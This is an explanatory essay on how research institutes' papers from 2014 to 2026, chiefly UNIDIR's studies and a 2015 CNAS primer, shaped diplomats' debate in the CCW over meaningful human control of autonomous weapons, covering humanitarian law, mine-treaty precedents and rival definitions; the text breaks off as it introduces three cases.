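# How expert studies shaped diplomats' understanding of human control over weapons, 2014–2026

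## Why diplomats needed outside studies on human control

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of the discussion concerns how much control people should keep over these weapons and what that control would have to consist of. Diplomats rarely have a background in weapon design or targeting, and from the start a handful of research institutes wrote papers to help them. Some ideas in those papers also appear in texts that states later drafted or agreed, but it is much harder to tell whether the papers were the source.

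### The weapon and the law

The definition covers some old weapons. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on warships that shoots at incoming missiles. The crew has only seconds to react to a missile, so they can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which it finds, tracks and fires at missiles without anyone's approval. The US Navy has used it since 1980, according to *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), an early paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). UNIDIR observed that some defensive systems of this kind had caused little debate in over 30 years of service, and linked this to their defensive use against objects, in surroundings with little else to hit. It expected people to judge a highly autonomous weapon very differently in a city. The definition excludes a remotely piloted drone as long as its pilot chooses the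 targets.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. The debate turns on three of its rules:

- Distinction obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only the military side.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
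- Precautions in attack oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, for example to check the target beforehand and to call the attack off if it turns out to be a civilian one.

The legal assessments all require someone who knows enough about the particular attack to make them. Autonomy can make this harder, as sensor-fused weapons show. A commander fires one over a chosen area, its sensors search for an object that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. The commander has no control after launch over which object that is. In a May 2014 memorandum to delegates, the British NGO Article 36 pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also match the pattern. So the commander has to know before firing what else in the area has a warm engine, and whether that is likely to change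 before the weapon strikes. This is manageable for a small area and a short search. With a larger area or a longer search, her information goes out of date, and eventually it becomes hard to argue that she has made the legal assessments at all.

In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence considered whether a weapon could make these assessments itself. The ministry called distinction and proportionality particularly difficult for a machine. But it held that an attack without human approval would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system assessed the principles of IHL appropriately, and it expected the necessary artificial intelligence in less than 15 years. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that proportionality has no fixed tipping point for a machine to find, that someone has to make a moral judgement, and that legal scholars and states differ even on which factors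 to weigh. Neither side disputed the rules, but they disagreed on whether a machine's calculation can count as the judgement the rules require, a disagreement that better sensors would not settle.

### A forum that decides by consensus

The CCW consists of a framework treaty and protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties normally meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every five years. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that most others support. UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and registered NGOs may attend meetings but have no part in decisions.

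Autonomous weapons reached the CCW quickly. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on them, and NGOs then urged the CCW's parties to convene a meeting, as the Arms Control Association recounted. In November the parties agreed to meet in May 2014. The meeting was informal, meaning that delegations had no text to negotiate. Its chair, the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, reported on the discussion under his own responsibility, according to the UN disarmament office's page *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Two more informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016.

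Since 2017 a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the work. Despite its name, delegates need not be experts, since any party may take part and each government decides whom to send. The GGE works by consensus, so its conclusions contain only what no government has refused.

The main dates, for most of which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* is a convenient record, are these:

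- 21 November 2012: the US Defense Department issues Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.
- 15 November 2013: the CCW's parties agree to take up autonomous weapons.
- 13–16 May 2014: the first informal meeting of experts takes place in Geneva.
- December 2016: the Fifth Review Conference sets up the GGE.
- 13–17 November 2017: the GGE meets for the first time.
- November 2019: the parties endorse guiding principles that the GGE has drawn up.
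- September 2026: the GGE reaches consensus on elements of a possible instrument.
- 21 November 2026: the Seventh Review Conference ends with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, its legal form still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

In 2014 the delegations began with almost no knowledge of autonomous weapons. The technical session on the provisional agenda of the CCW (2014) began with the difference between autonomy and automaticity. The organisers had asked outsiders to open it, including Raja Chatila of France's national research centre and the American analyst Paul Scharre. According to the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI, France and the United States thought it was too early even to define the weapon. Six months later American diplomats still wanted further work "to help shape our understanding"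 of the technology (*U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, 2014).

UNIDIR described governments as "unsure of what they need to know". Policy-makers had to become familiar with scientific concepts that might well change faster than they could learn them. UNIDIR also noted that much of the available information about military interest in autonomy came from only a few countries, so diplomats from other countries could not count on their own armed forces for answers.

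The problem was probably worse for small missions in Geneva, which may have one diplomat covering all of disarmament and no engineer or military officer to consult. The shortage was surely uneven, since the larger military powers could bring their own specialists, but it persisted. When the parties renewed the GGE's mandate in 2023, they still asked it to bring in legal, military and technological expertise.

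### Two phrases for the human role

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a paper that the NGO Article 36 published on 23 April 2013, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London. A month earlier, a British minister had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 objected that this promise excludes hardly anything, because some human sets the parameters of every mission. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and named some minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object was suggested as a target, the aim of the mission and the likely effects. A person has to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome. Article 36 tied control to the individual attack because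 commanders make their legal judgements attack by attack. Others soon used the phrase without mentioning individual attacks, as UNIDIR noticed, and left open what people were supposed to control.

The United States had chosen different words five months earlier. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), issued as Directive 3000.09, requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls it the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. "Control" suggests a hold over the weapon while it operates, whereas a commander can complete a "judgment" before launch. "Appropriate" also lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation, and the Department did not define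 it. The contrast is easy to overstate, though, since Article 36's own 2014 memorandum listed "appropriate" human judgement among the terms for the same or a similar concept.

The rest of the directive was a good deal more concrete. The Department of Defense already required:

- rigorous tests of hardware and software under realistic conditions and against an adversary who adapts, with new tests after later changes to the system;
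- a limit on time, so that the weapon completes its engagement within the period that the commander intended, or else stops or asks an operator before it continues;
- protection against failures and against outsiders who might take over the system;
- an interface that trained operators readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off;
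- training and doctrine that teach operators and commanders the limits of the system's autonomy;
- legal review and, for weapons outside certain exempt classes, approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

One of the exemptions covered weapons that defended crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided a human supervised them and they did not select people as targets. Phalanx seems to fit this description. In an urgent military need, the senior officials could also ask for a waiver of everything except the legal review. Even with these gaps, the US delegation arrived in Geneva in 2014 with tests, time limits and interface rules already in force at home. Where the same measures appear in a later study or draft text, they may have come from Washington.

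The Department of Defense kept the phrase about human judgment when it reissued its policy as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the new version as a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the first. The policy may change, since a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, an Argentine reprint of a Bloomberg story.

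### The institutes and their papers

Five institutions wrote most of the studies that matter here.

- UNIDIR, an autonomous institute within the United Nations, has the task of linking researchers and governments on disarmament. It writes framing papers, primers for non-technical readers and comparisons of states' proposals.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington that works on US national security and defence policy, and publishes primers and policy reports.
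- The ICRC has a mandate from states to protect victims of armed conflict and to promote IHL, and it publishes reports of its expert meetings as well as legal positions.
- The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) does independent research on conflict, armaments and arms control, mostly in the form of long reports, data sets and a yearbook.
- The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers from several countries with its secretariat in Berlin, formed in 2017 to advise the GGE and wrote short reports for its sessions.

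The organizations producing these studies differed in whether they advocated a particular policy. UNIDIR said its first project would provide insights and conceptual frameworks rather than specific policy recommendations. The ICRC now openly asks for a binding treaty, and in November 2026 it regretted that the Review Conference had not agreed to negotiate one, as Anews reported. By 2021, UNIDIR alone had produced 15 in-depth studies and taken 198 experts from 75 countries through table-top exercises on autonomy in targeting.

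Delegations can take words, distinctions and options from outside studies. Useful terms were scarce. UNIDIR found people talking about "drones", "robots", "killer robots" and "supervised autonomy", some meaning a type of machine and others a characteristic or a use. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Where every party has a veto, a term must also be acceptable to governments with opposed aims.

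A good distinction helps a delegation say more precisely what it objects to. UNIDIR suggested asking which of a weapon's functions are autonomous, since few people mind if it navigates by itself but many mind if it picks its own targets. Article 36 distinguished human presence from human control. It gave the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information, who is "in the loop", in the military phrase, but has very little control.

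The options under discussion in 2014 were broad: a ban, a moratorium, national self-regulation, or waiting to see what happened. Outside papers could identify options between a ban and no new rule, often by describing what armed forces already did. For example, Article 36 told delegates that operators of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, could program it to accept targets only inside a designated area. A diplomat who knew that could propose limiting the search area and ask the governments that owned such missiles how large an area they allowed.

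## UNIDIR's first papers, 2014–2017: control over what, and by what limits

In 2014, with Dutch and Swiss funding, UNIDIR published two short papers on autonomous weapons, one in May on how to frame the debate and one later in the year on meaningful human control. For the May paper, UNIDIR held a three-day meeting in March with specialists in human rights, ethics, artificial intelligence, military strategy and other fields. They included Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur who had called for a moratorium, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, the NGO that had coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Moyes also took part in the expert meeting behind the later paper. UNIDIR's interest in meaningful human control was therefore not independent of Article 36, and should not count as separate evidence that experts were converging on the idea.

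### Against starting from the technology

Negotiators in the CCW have usually described a class of weapon by its technical features and then bargained over which versions to restrict. UNIDIR advised against this for autonomous weapons, at least at first. An operator may be able to switch autonomy on for one mission and off for the next, so a description of the hardware can miss it. A technical definition fixed too early would also be easy to get around. Armed forces tend to find new uses for what they own, and UNIDIR reported a concern that autonomous weapons would start out in uncluttered surroundings and steadily move into more complicated ones, perhaps without a new legal review.

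UNIDIR also thought that talk about technology narrows the options, because promoters of an invention like to present a choice between adopting it fully and doing without it. Armed forces can combine people and machines instead. UNIDIR did not think it obvious that commanders wanted all the autonomy engineers might one day offer. In many armed forces, decisions about attacks were moving to higher levels of command, since a mistaken attack can be politically damaging, and a weapon that makes such decisions by itself goes against that trend.

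In place of a definition, UNIDIR offered seven variables from unpublished work by Kris Hammond, one of its experts:

- whether the weapon sets its own goals and plans;
- how predictable its actions are;
- how often and how precisely people communicate with it;
- how deeply it reasons;
- how good its sensors are, and how well it combines what they detect;
- where it may operate;
- what actions it can take.

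The variables affect one another. A weapon is more predictable in a simple environment, but limiting it to a few possible actions also makes it more predictable, even in a complex environment. Governments could therefore make the same weapon acceptable in more than one way, for example by keeping it out of cities or by restricting what it can do there.

UNIDIR wrote little about meaningful human control in May. It liked the attention to people's responsibilities and suggested tying the phrase to "attacks", which the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence against the adversary. A programmer can set the bounds of a mission in advance, such as the area, the duration and what the weapon does if the situation is ambiguous. UNIDIR asked whether such bounds are an adequate form of human control or merely a replacement for it, but did not answer.

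### Control over what?

On 20 May 2014, four days after the CCW's first informal meeting closed, UNIDIR held a second expert meeting in Geneva, recorded in Monash University's *Second UNIDIR Expert Meeting on The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). UNIDIR's later paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), examined what people were supposed to control.

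UNIDIR identified three things that human control could apply to: the weapon system, its critical functions (the ICRC's term, which then covered acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) and the individual attack. It accepted all three as valid and asked only that people say which one they meant.

The readings can lead to opposite verdicts on the same weapon, such as the naval gun Phalanx. A crew that can switch the gun off at any time controls the weapon system, but in automatic mode nobody controls the critical functions. Whether anyone controls the attack depends on how much counts as one attack. If every burst of fire is an attack, the crew controls none of them, but if defending the ship against a whole salvo is one attack, the crew decided on it by switching to automatic. A delegation could therefore endorse meaningful human control and either keep Phalanx or ask for a ban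 on it, without contradicting itself.

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, noted that states had also not settled which level of command they meant. The commander who sets the rules of engagement has a different kind of control from the commander who orders a particular attack, and the person who carries out the attack may have a third kind.

The terms "meaningful" and "human control" are as open to interpretation as the question of what should be controlled. UNIDIR considered "meaningful" inherently subjective and said it might refer to whether a person has enough time to intervene, exercise judgement or break off an attack. Some take "human control" to mean that an operator watches the weapon and makes all critical decisions. Others think good design and reliable performance provide control without a person approving each attack, and UNIDIR saw versions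 of this view in both the American directive and British policy.

Even so, UNIDIR saw several strengths in the phrase. People without technical knowledge can use it, which mattered for small delegations. It expresses an aim that governments may share, to keep some form of control over all weapons, and they can discuss it without predicting how robotics will develop. It fits IHL, which presupposes some human judgement and makes people responsible for their decisions. It also leaves room for ethics and for the "dictates of the public conscience", an old treaty formula that protects people where no specific rule applies. UNIDIR preferred the phrase to describing humans as "in" or "on" the loop, which it found ambiguous. It also called "judgment", the word the United States had chosen, more passive than "control", which was hardly a neutral comparison.

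UNIDIR thought states would have to answer some harder questions if they wanted to establish a norm on human control and not only discuss it. Military control is a chain of steps that includes collecting intelligence, identifying the target, weighing proportionality and deciding to attack. States would have to decide whether people must control every step to the same degree, and whether the norm would cast doubt on weapons already in service. They would also have to explain how anyone could exercise control when an enemy jams the link to the weapon, or when two equally advanced opponents fight faster than people can follow.

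The questions about jamming and speed seem the most difficult, because armed forces most want autonomy in those situations. If control requires a person who can step in during the attack, it rules out autonomous weapons where they are most useful. The alternative is to accept limits that people set beforehand, and then the choice of limits matters a great deal.

### Eight parameters

UNIDIR went on to list eight parameters that shape human control over weapons, and it had doubts about all of them.

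To control a weapon, the operator and the commander must first understand what it does and with what effects, and combine this with what they know about the target area. If the weapon itself assesses the context and its effects differ from what the commander intended, it is unclear who is responsible. UNIDIR recommended studying Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's anti-rocket system, because they had caused so little concern.

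Limits on space would confine a weapon to specific environments, and UNIDIR considered this a reasonable way to keep it predictable. But UNIDIR questioned whether such limits would hold, because armed forces have always put weapons to uses they were not designed for.

A time limit would let a weapon operate at a high level of autonomy only for as long as its mission was expected to take. After that it would have to return to direct human control or await redeployment. UNIDIR thought this suited long missions at sea, where communication is difficult or impossible. But a user might reactivate the weapon at the end of every period, and it is hard to verify that a weapon out of contact has stopped.

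Predictability depends largely on function, space and time. A weapon that behaves predictably at sea or in the air may not do so in a city, and its programmer may foresee behaviour that surprises the commander. UNIDIR also distinguished a weapon's actions from their results. For example, a commander who fires a sensor-fused weapon can predict its action without knowing what it will hit.

States might allow more autonomy in weapons used against materiel than in those used against people. UNIDIR repeated its doubt about this distinction, that weapons will be used only for their intended purpose, and added that a weapon aimed at an object in a town can severely affect civilians.

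Stationary weapons that defend a place may likewise be more acceptable than mobile weapons that search for targets. Some mobile ones were already in service, such as Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area and attacks without a human approving the specific target. UNIDIR repeated Paul Scharre's question about why so few countries deployed weapons of this kind when the technology was fairly accessible. UNIDIR itself had doubts about the stationary weapons, because staying in one place does not help a weapon distinguish civilians or judge proportionality.

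Setting a standard of compliance for weapons is difficult because soldiers must obey IHL every time, and may be punished if they do not, while no machine always works without error. It is unclear whether states would accept a lower standard for a weapon, and whether anyone could lawfully deploy one knowing that it will sometimes break the rules. UNIDIR asked what could replace punishment for an object, and had no answer.

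On verifying compliance with whatever norm states adopt, UNIDIR suggested looking first at how governments report on existing weapons and whether they would extend that reporting to autonomous ones. It also proposed judging good faith by whether more countries would publish their policies, as the United States had.

These parameters are of different kinds. A commander or a treaty can impose limits on space, time, targets and movement. Those limits, together with the user's knowledge of the weapon, are supposed to provide predictability. Compliance and verification arise only once there is a rule to comply with. UNIDIR did not sort the parameters this way or say how much of one could make up for a lack of another.

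The paper repeatedly raises the concern that armed forces will use weapons outside their intended role. This is a serious objection to a treaty that restricts only how engineers design a weapon. It is a weaker objection to a rule on use, which would still bind a commander who used a naval weapon in a city.

### What mine law already required

UNIDIR could point to existing law for time limits. The older precedent is the Hague Convention of 1907 on automatic submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. The drafters conceded in the preamble that they could not forbid such mines and wished at least to restrict them. Article 1 prohibits unanchored mines unless they are built to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. The parties therefore tolerated a weapon that nobody controlled, but only for an hour, and they required the limit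 to be built into the mine.

Docherty (2018), in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, cited the same rule on behalf of Human Rights Watch and told delegates it implied that sea mines are unacceptably dangerous without human control. The convention does not go that far. Its one-hour rule covers only drifting mines. An anchored mine has to become harmless if it breaks loose, but while it stays anchored, the belligerents promise only to do their utmost to make it harmless within a limited time.

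The convention binds the parties in a war only if all the belligerents have joined it. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* found that the convention had never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, although it influenced customary law.

The CCW's own amended *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) is a better precedent. It sets different conditions for different ways of laying land mines. Artillery or aircraft may scatter anti-personnel mines only if the mines destroy and deactivate themselves as a technical annex requires. Soldiers who lay such mines on the spot may use longer-lived ones, but they must mark, fence and monitor the area, and clear the mines before abandoning it. For mines that throw their fragments in a narrow arc, the protocol waives marking and fencing for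 up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays right beside them and monitors the area to keep civilians out.

So the protocol accepts either human supervision or built-in limits. A mine may stay active if soldiers watch over it, but if they cannot, a mechanism has to destroy or disable it. UNIDIR cited the protocol only for its time limits, but the option of replacing supervision with built-in limits is arguably more useful for autonomous weapons. It suggests that states could demand such limits from a government that wants to send a weapon beyond the reach of communications. The protocol is also stricter on scattered mines meant for people than on those meant for vehicles, which need a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism only "to the extent feasible". UNIDIR's distinction between materiel and human targets thus had a precedent in the same treaty.

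Harpy is only partly comparable to a land mine. A mine stays where someone put it, but Harpy travels in search of a target, so an hour of activity exposes many more people and objects to it. A limit on how long it operates would therefore have to come with a limit on the area it can search.

### Two rival frames

Speakers at the first CCW meeting had proposed other ways to organize the discussion, and UNIDIR compared two of them with meaningful human control.

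One was the predictability of compliance with IHL. Its supporters assume that the law already balances ethical and military considerations, so that states need only find out whether a particular weapon would obey the rules. In theory, engineers could measure this before deployment and compare the result with the record of human soldiers. UNIDIR had several objections:

- Conditions in a test may not match those at the time and place of use.
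- The figures would probably come from the best available systems, while other manufacturers' copies and units' own modifications would do worse.
- The weapon needs data that stand in for legal judgements. UNIDIR asked whether an algorithm that classifies all males between 15 and 45 as combatants would be acceptable.
- The frame takes for granted that states have already written every relevant ethical concern into the law.

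The other frame, human intent, would require that some person's intent always be part of a decision to attack with potentially lethal consequences. This reflects the widespread feeling that nobody should die because of a machine's decision that no human intended. But intent is hard to prove, and UNIDIR asked whose intent would count. If a designer's or programmer's intent is enough, almost any weapon would meet the requirement. UNIDIR also suspected that the frame was too narrow to cover all the ethical concerns.

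UNIDIR concluded that meaningful human control contains both ideas, and that supporters of all three frames therefore had common ground. Part of this is easy to see, because predictability is one of the eight parameters and it would be strange to call an attack controlled if it did not carry out what somebody intended.

But the two sides share less common ground than UNIDIR suggested. Advocates of human control regard predictability as necessary, while supporters of the compliance frame can regard it as sufficient. The British doctrine note of 2011 took the second view, under which someone could accept every test of predictability that Article 36 might propose and still see no need for a person to decide on the attack.

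### Does the phrase need a definition?

UNIDIR suggested that states might not have to define meaningful human control precisely. Treaties on international humanitarian law leave other central terms undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", and states have still accepted them. UNIDIR was also encouraged that the United States and Britain already had policies that called for human judgment or human control.

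Human Rights Watch (2015) counted nearly two-thirds of the government statements at the April 2015 CCW meeting as citing the need for meaningful human control. That figure may overstate how much agreement there was. In April, Article 36 (2015) described the phrase as a way of structuring the debate and insisted that it was not a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons. In November, Human Rights Watch (2015) told the CCW's parties that requiring meaningful human control was the same as a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons.

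Governments could mean much less by "meaningful human control". Crootof imagined three states that all endorse the phrase. One requires informed human approval of every action the weapon takes, another requires only that an operator be able to veto them, and the third regards the original programming as sufficient control. The Czech Republic supported the phrase in April 2015 but admitted that the challenge was to establish what it would entail. According to the chair's report on that meeting, several states found the concept too vague and subjective.

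Crootof still sided with UNIDIR. She argued that states often agree first on a vague principle, such as everyone's right to life, and work out its content later. She added that a flexible standard can rule out extreme cases while adapting to new technology. Her main example was the rule against inherently indiscriminate weapons. Campaigners said it already outlawed anti-personnel mines, but the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were lawful.

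That example can equally support the opposite argument. The vague rule did not settle the question of anti-personnel mines, so those who wanted a ban had to negotiate a separate treaty. "Unnecessary suffering" is also an odd model for a new term, because the prohibition dates from 1868 and states have had a long time to apply it to actual weapons, while in 2014 nobody had yet applied "meaningful human control" to anything.

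Crootof did want to limit the vagueness by ruling out any reading of the phrase that would override distinction, proportionality or precautions in attack. Her example was a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a pilot. A very strict standard of control might favour the bomber, even if the munition would kill fewer civilians. This argument is persuasive for anyone who values human control because it protects people, but it will not persuade those who, like the supporters of the intent frame, hold that a machine's decision to kill is wrong in itself.

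UNIDIR's claim seems right for a discussion but not for a legal rule. A loose phrase got governments with opposed aims to discuss the same subject, and UNIDIR called it an approach to the discussion, not a solution. But as a legal obligation, it would let every government certify its own weapons. The eight parameters could have given the rule some content, but UNIDIR offered them for consideration and proposed no limits.

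### Briefings and the 2017 primer

UNIDIR also presented its work to diplomats in person at a 75-minute lunchtime event on 16 October, as the agenda of its *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014) shows. Moyes presented meaningful human control over individual attacks, Hanne Eggen Røislien of the Norwegian Cyber Force applied the idea to cyberweapons, and UNIDIR's John Borrie spoke about catastrophic accidents in complex systems. A Swiss ambassador opened the event and a Dutch diplomat was to close it. Both their governments funded the project. In November, CNAS's *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014) summarized the second paper for readers in Washington and called it an important contribution.

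UNIDIR then kept up its presence at the CCW. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists Jarmo Sareva of UNIDIR among the speakers in the general debate of 13 April 2015. Side events for delegates followed at the Palais des Nations in Geneva:

- On 11 November 2015, UNIDIR's *Considering the Drivers for the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015) took up the economic motives for autonomy and developments in cyber technology and artificial intelligence.
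- On 11 April 2016, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) turned to technological, strategic and unintentional risks, which it thought the debate had neglected in favour of legal and ethical ones.
- On 14 November 2017, during the GGE's first session, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) presented future scenarios, since delegates had no shared picture of what such weapons might look like.

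Invitations and agendas prove that UNIDIR offered these briefings, but not who came or what they took away.

By 2017 the parties had asked the GGE to identify the characteristics of autonomous weapons and draft a working definition, work that UNIDIR had advised them to postpone. With German funding, UNIDIR wrote a primer for the parties, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies: Concerns, Characteristics and Definitional Approaches* (2017), which compared three ways to define autonomous weapons.

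A technology-centred definition describes a physical object. UNIDIR repeated its earlier objections to this kind of definition and added new cases. An offensive and a defensive system may be physically identical and differ only in when their users let them fire. An autonomous supply convoy with a gun for self-defence could fall outside the definition because nobody designed it primarily as a weapon, even though it has the same sensors and gun as a system that the definition covers.

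A human-centred definition, such as one based on meaningful human control, describes a weapon by what its user still does. UNIDIR again praised this approach as accessible, but now also saw practical problems. Automation changes how people behave, sometimes for the worse, and a system is hard to test if a human counts as part of it.

A functional definition lists the tasks that people have handed to the weapon. The ICRC's critical functions are the main example. This approach does not depend on the state of technology, but it may cover many weapons already in use.

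UNIDIR's most useful addition was to put these approaches in order. It proposed that states first agree on the role they want people to keep, then identify the tasks where autonomy would threaten that role, and only then discuss which technical features a weapon needs or must not have. The technical definition would thus depend on the role chosen for people. UNIDIR also separated the definition of autonomous weapons from the choice of which ones to regulate. Governments seemed to fear that a broad definition would cast doubt on weapons they already owned, but they could accept one and still regulate only some of the weapons it covered.

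Six sample definitions showed how much depended on this.

| Source of the definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Difficulty that UNIDIR saw |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | It selects and engages targets that match preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Leaves out weapons that someone can still recall |
| France | It has no human supervision and no link to the chain of command, and most likely learns by itself | Leaves out weapons that occasionally check in with a commander |
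| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and chooses its own course of action | Unclear how anyone could test for such understanding |
| United States | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Unclear when "selection" happens if the weapon can recognize several types of target |
| ICRC | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | The explanation of "select" may be circular |
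| Switzerland | It carries out tasks that IHL governs and wholly or partly replaces a human in the use of force | May cover almost every present-day weapon |

The French definition excludes existing automatic systems such as Phalanx. The American definition covers weapons that select and engage targets under human supervision, which appears to include Phalanx in automatic mode. Two delegations could therefore agree to regulate "autonomous weapons" while disagreeing about whether any existed.

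The primer also made UNIDIR's vocabulary more precise by distinguishing predictability from reliability. Predictability means knowing what a system will do, while reliability means that it performs consistently well. A weapon can therefore be predictable but unreliable, for example if engineers know that its sensor always fails in fog.

UNIDIR's new material on machine learning raised a more serious problem for the 2014 parameters. A weapon that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the system that engineers tested. If they freeze its learning beforehand, it may still classify objects with high confidence in surroundings unlike anything in its training data. Limits on space and time can reduce both risks by reducing how much the weapon encounters, but a commander cannot use them to predict how it will respond.

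## The 2015 CNAS primer: a definition tested against weapons already in use

UNIDIR had suggested that states could work with the phrase "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely. Two analysts at CNAS, a Washington think tank, thought this was risky. They were Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, who had been an invited speaker at the CCW's first meeting. They published *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* on 16 March 2015, four weeks before the second meeting. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that an undefined phrase could become a platitude that only appears to resolve the problem, and that it could lead to flawed policy once it was part of international discussions. They proposed a definition of their own.

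### What a definition has to allow and exclude

Horowitz and Scharre read the definitions that supporters of the phrase had proposed, then looked at how people controlled weapons in combat at the time. They rejected any definition that would rule out weapons that armed forces already used without controversy.

They had a political and an analytical reason for this test. Politically, governments are unlikely to adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they already rely on, including some that make civilian casualties less likely. Analytically, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was mostly worried about future weapons, and a definition that condemns much of today's arsenal cannot be used to explain what autonomy would add. The analytical reason is the better one, since it would hold even if governments were willing to accept any definition.

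Horowitz and Scharre used the familiar case of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. A useful definition would have to exclude this person but count a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see as having meaningful control. The two cases can look alike because the pilot is also reacting to what a machine displays. They wrote that the difference is that the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful.

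The definition would also have to work for every kind of warfare. One that suits soldiers storming a building may make no sense for aircraft attacking an enemy formation, or for a submarine.

### The criteria of Article 36 and ICRAC

Horowitz and Scharre examined two lists. The older one, from Article 36 in 2013, required adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Article 36 accepted that a single attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need separate, timely consideration of the target, the context and the effects.

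The second list came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an NGO of academics that has no connection with the ICRC. The two lists are not fully independent, because Article 36 mentioned in 2013 that its own staff belonged to ICRAC. ICRAC's *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014), which Denise Garcia delivered to the CCW on 14 May 2014, set out three minimum conditions:

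- A commander or operator has full contextual and situational awareness of the target area, and can perceive and react to any change since the planning of the attack.
- Someone takes an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, on whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and on the likely incidental and accidental effects.
- There is a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

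Horowitz and Scharre found in both lists the idea that a human should act on the basis of information. They preferred Article 36's "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness, which they thought commanders had lacked since at least the invention of the catapult. They objected to the third condition because nobody can call back a thrown stone. Scharre had made the same argument in July 2014 in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, writing that a strict reading of ICRAC's conditions would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult and that the conditions were hard to take seriously as a minimum.

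This was somewhat unfair to ICRAC. In the same statement, ICRAC said that some automatic defences against incoming munitions, including Phalanx, "may be acceptable" when people use them defensively against military objects. ICRAC's reasons were that these systems repeat a small set of programmed actions in predictable and fairly empty surroundings, and that people monitor them constantly and can shut them down rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre left this passage out. But ICRAC did not explain how a weapon could be acceptable while failing a minimum condition for meaningful control, so its position either relied on an unstated exception or was inconsistent.

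ICRAC wanted meaningful control in order to "counter the limitations of automation", so its third condition may make sense for autonomous weapons even if it is absurd for stones. A person who throws a stone has already chosen the target, but when a weapon chooses its own target, there is more need for someone who can abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre tested the condition as a rule for all weapons, which is how many campaigners presented meaningful human control.

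### Three cases

Horowitz and Scharre described how people control weapons in ground combat, in the air, at sea and in automated defence. Three of these cases best show how the test works.

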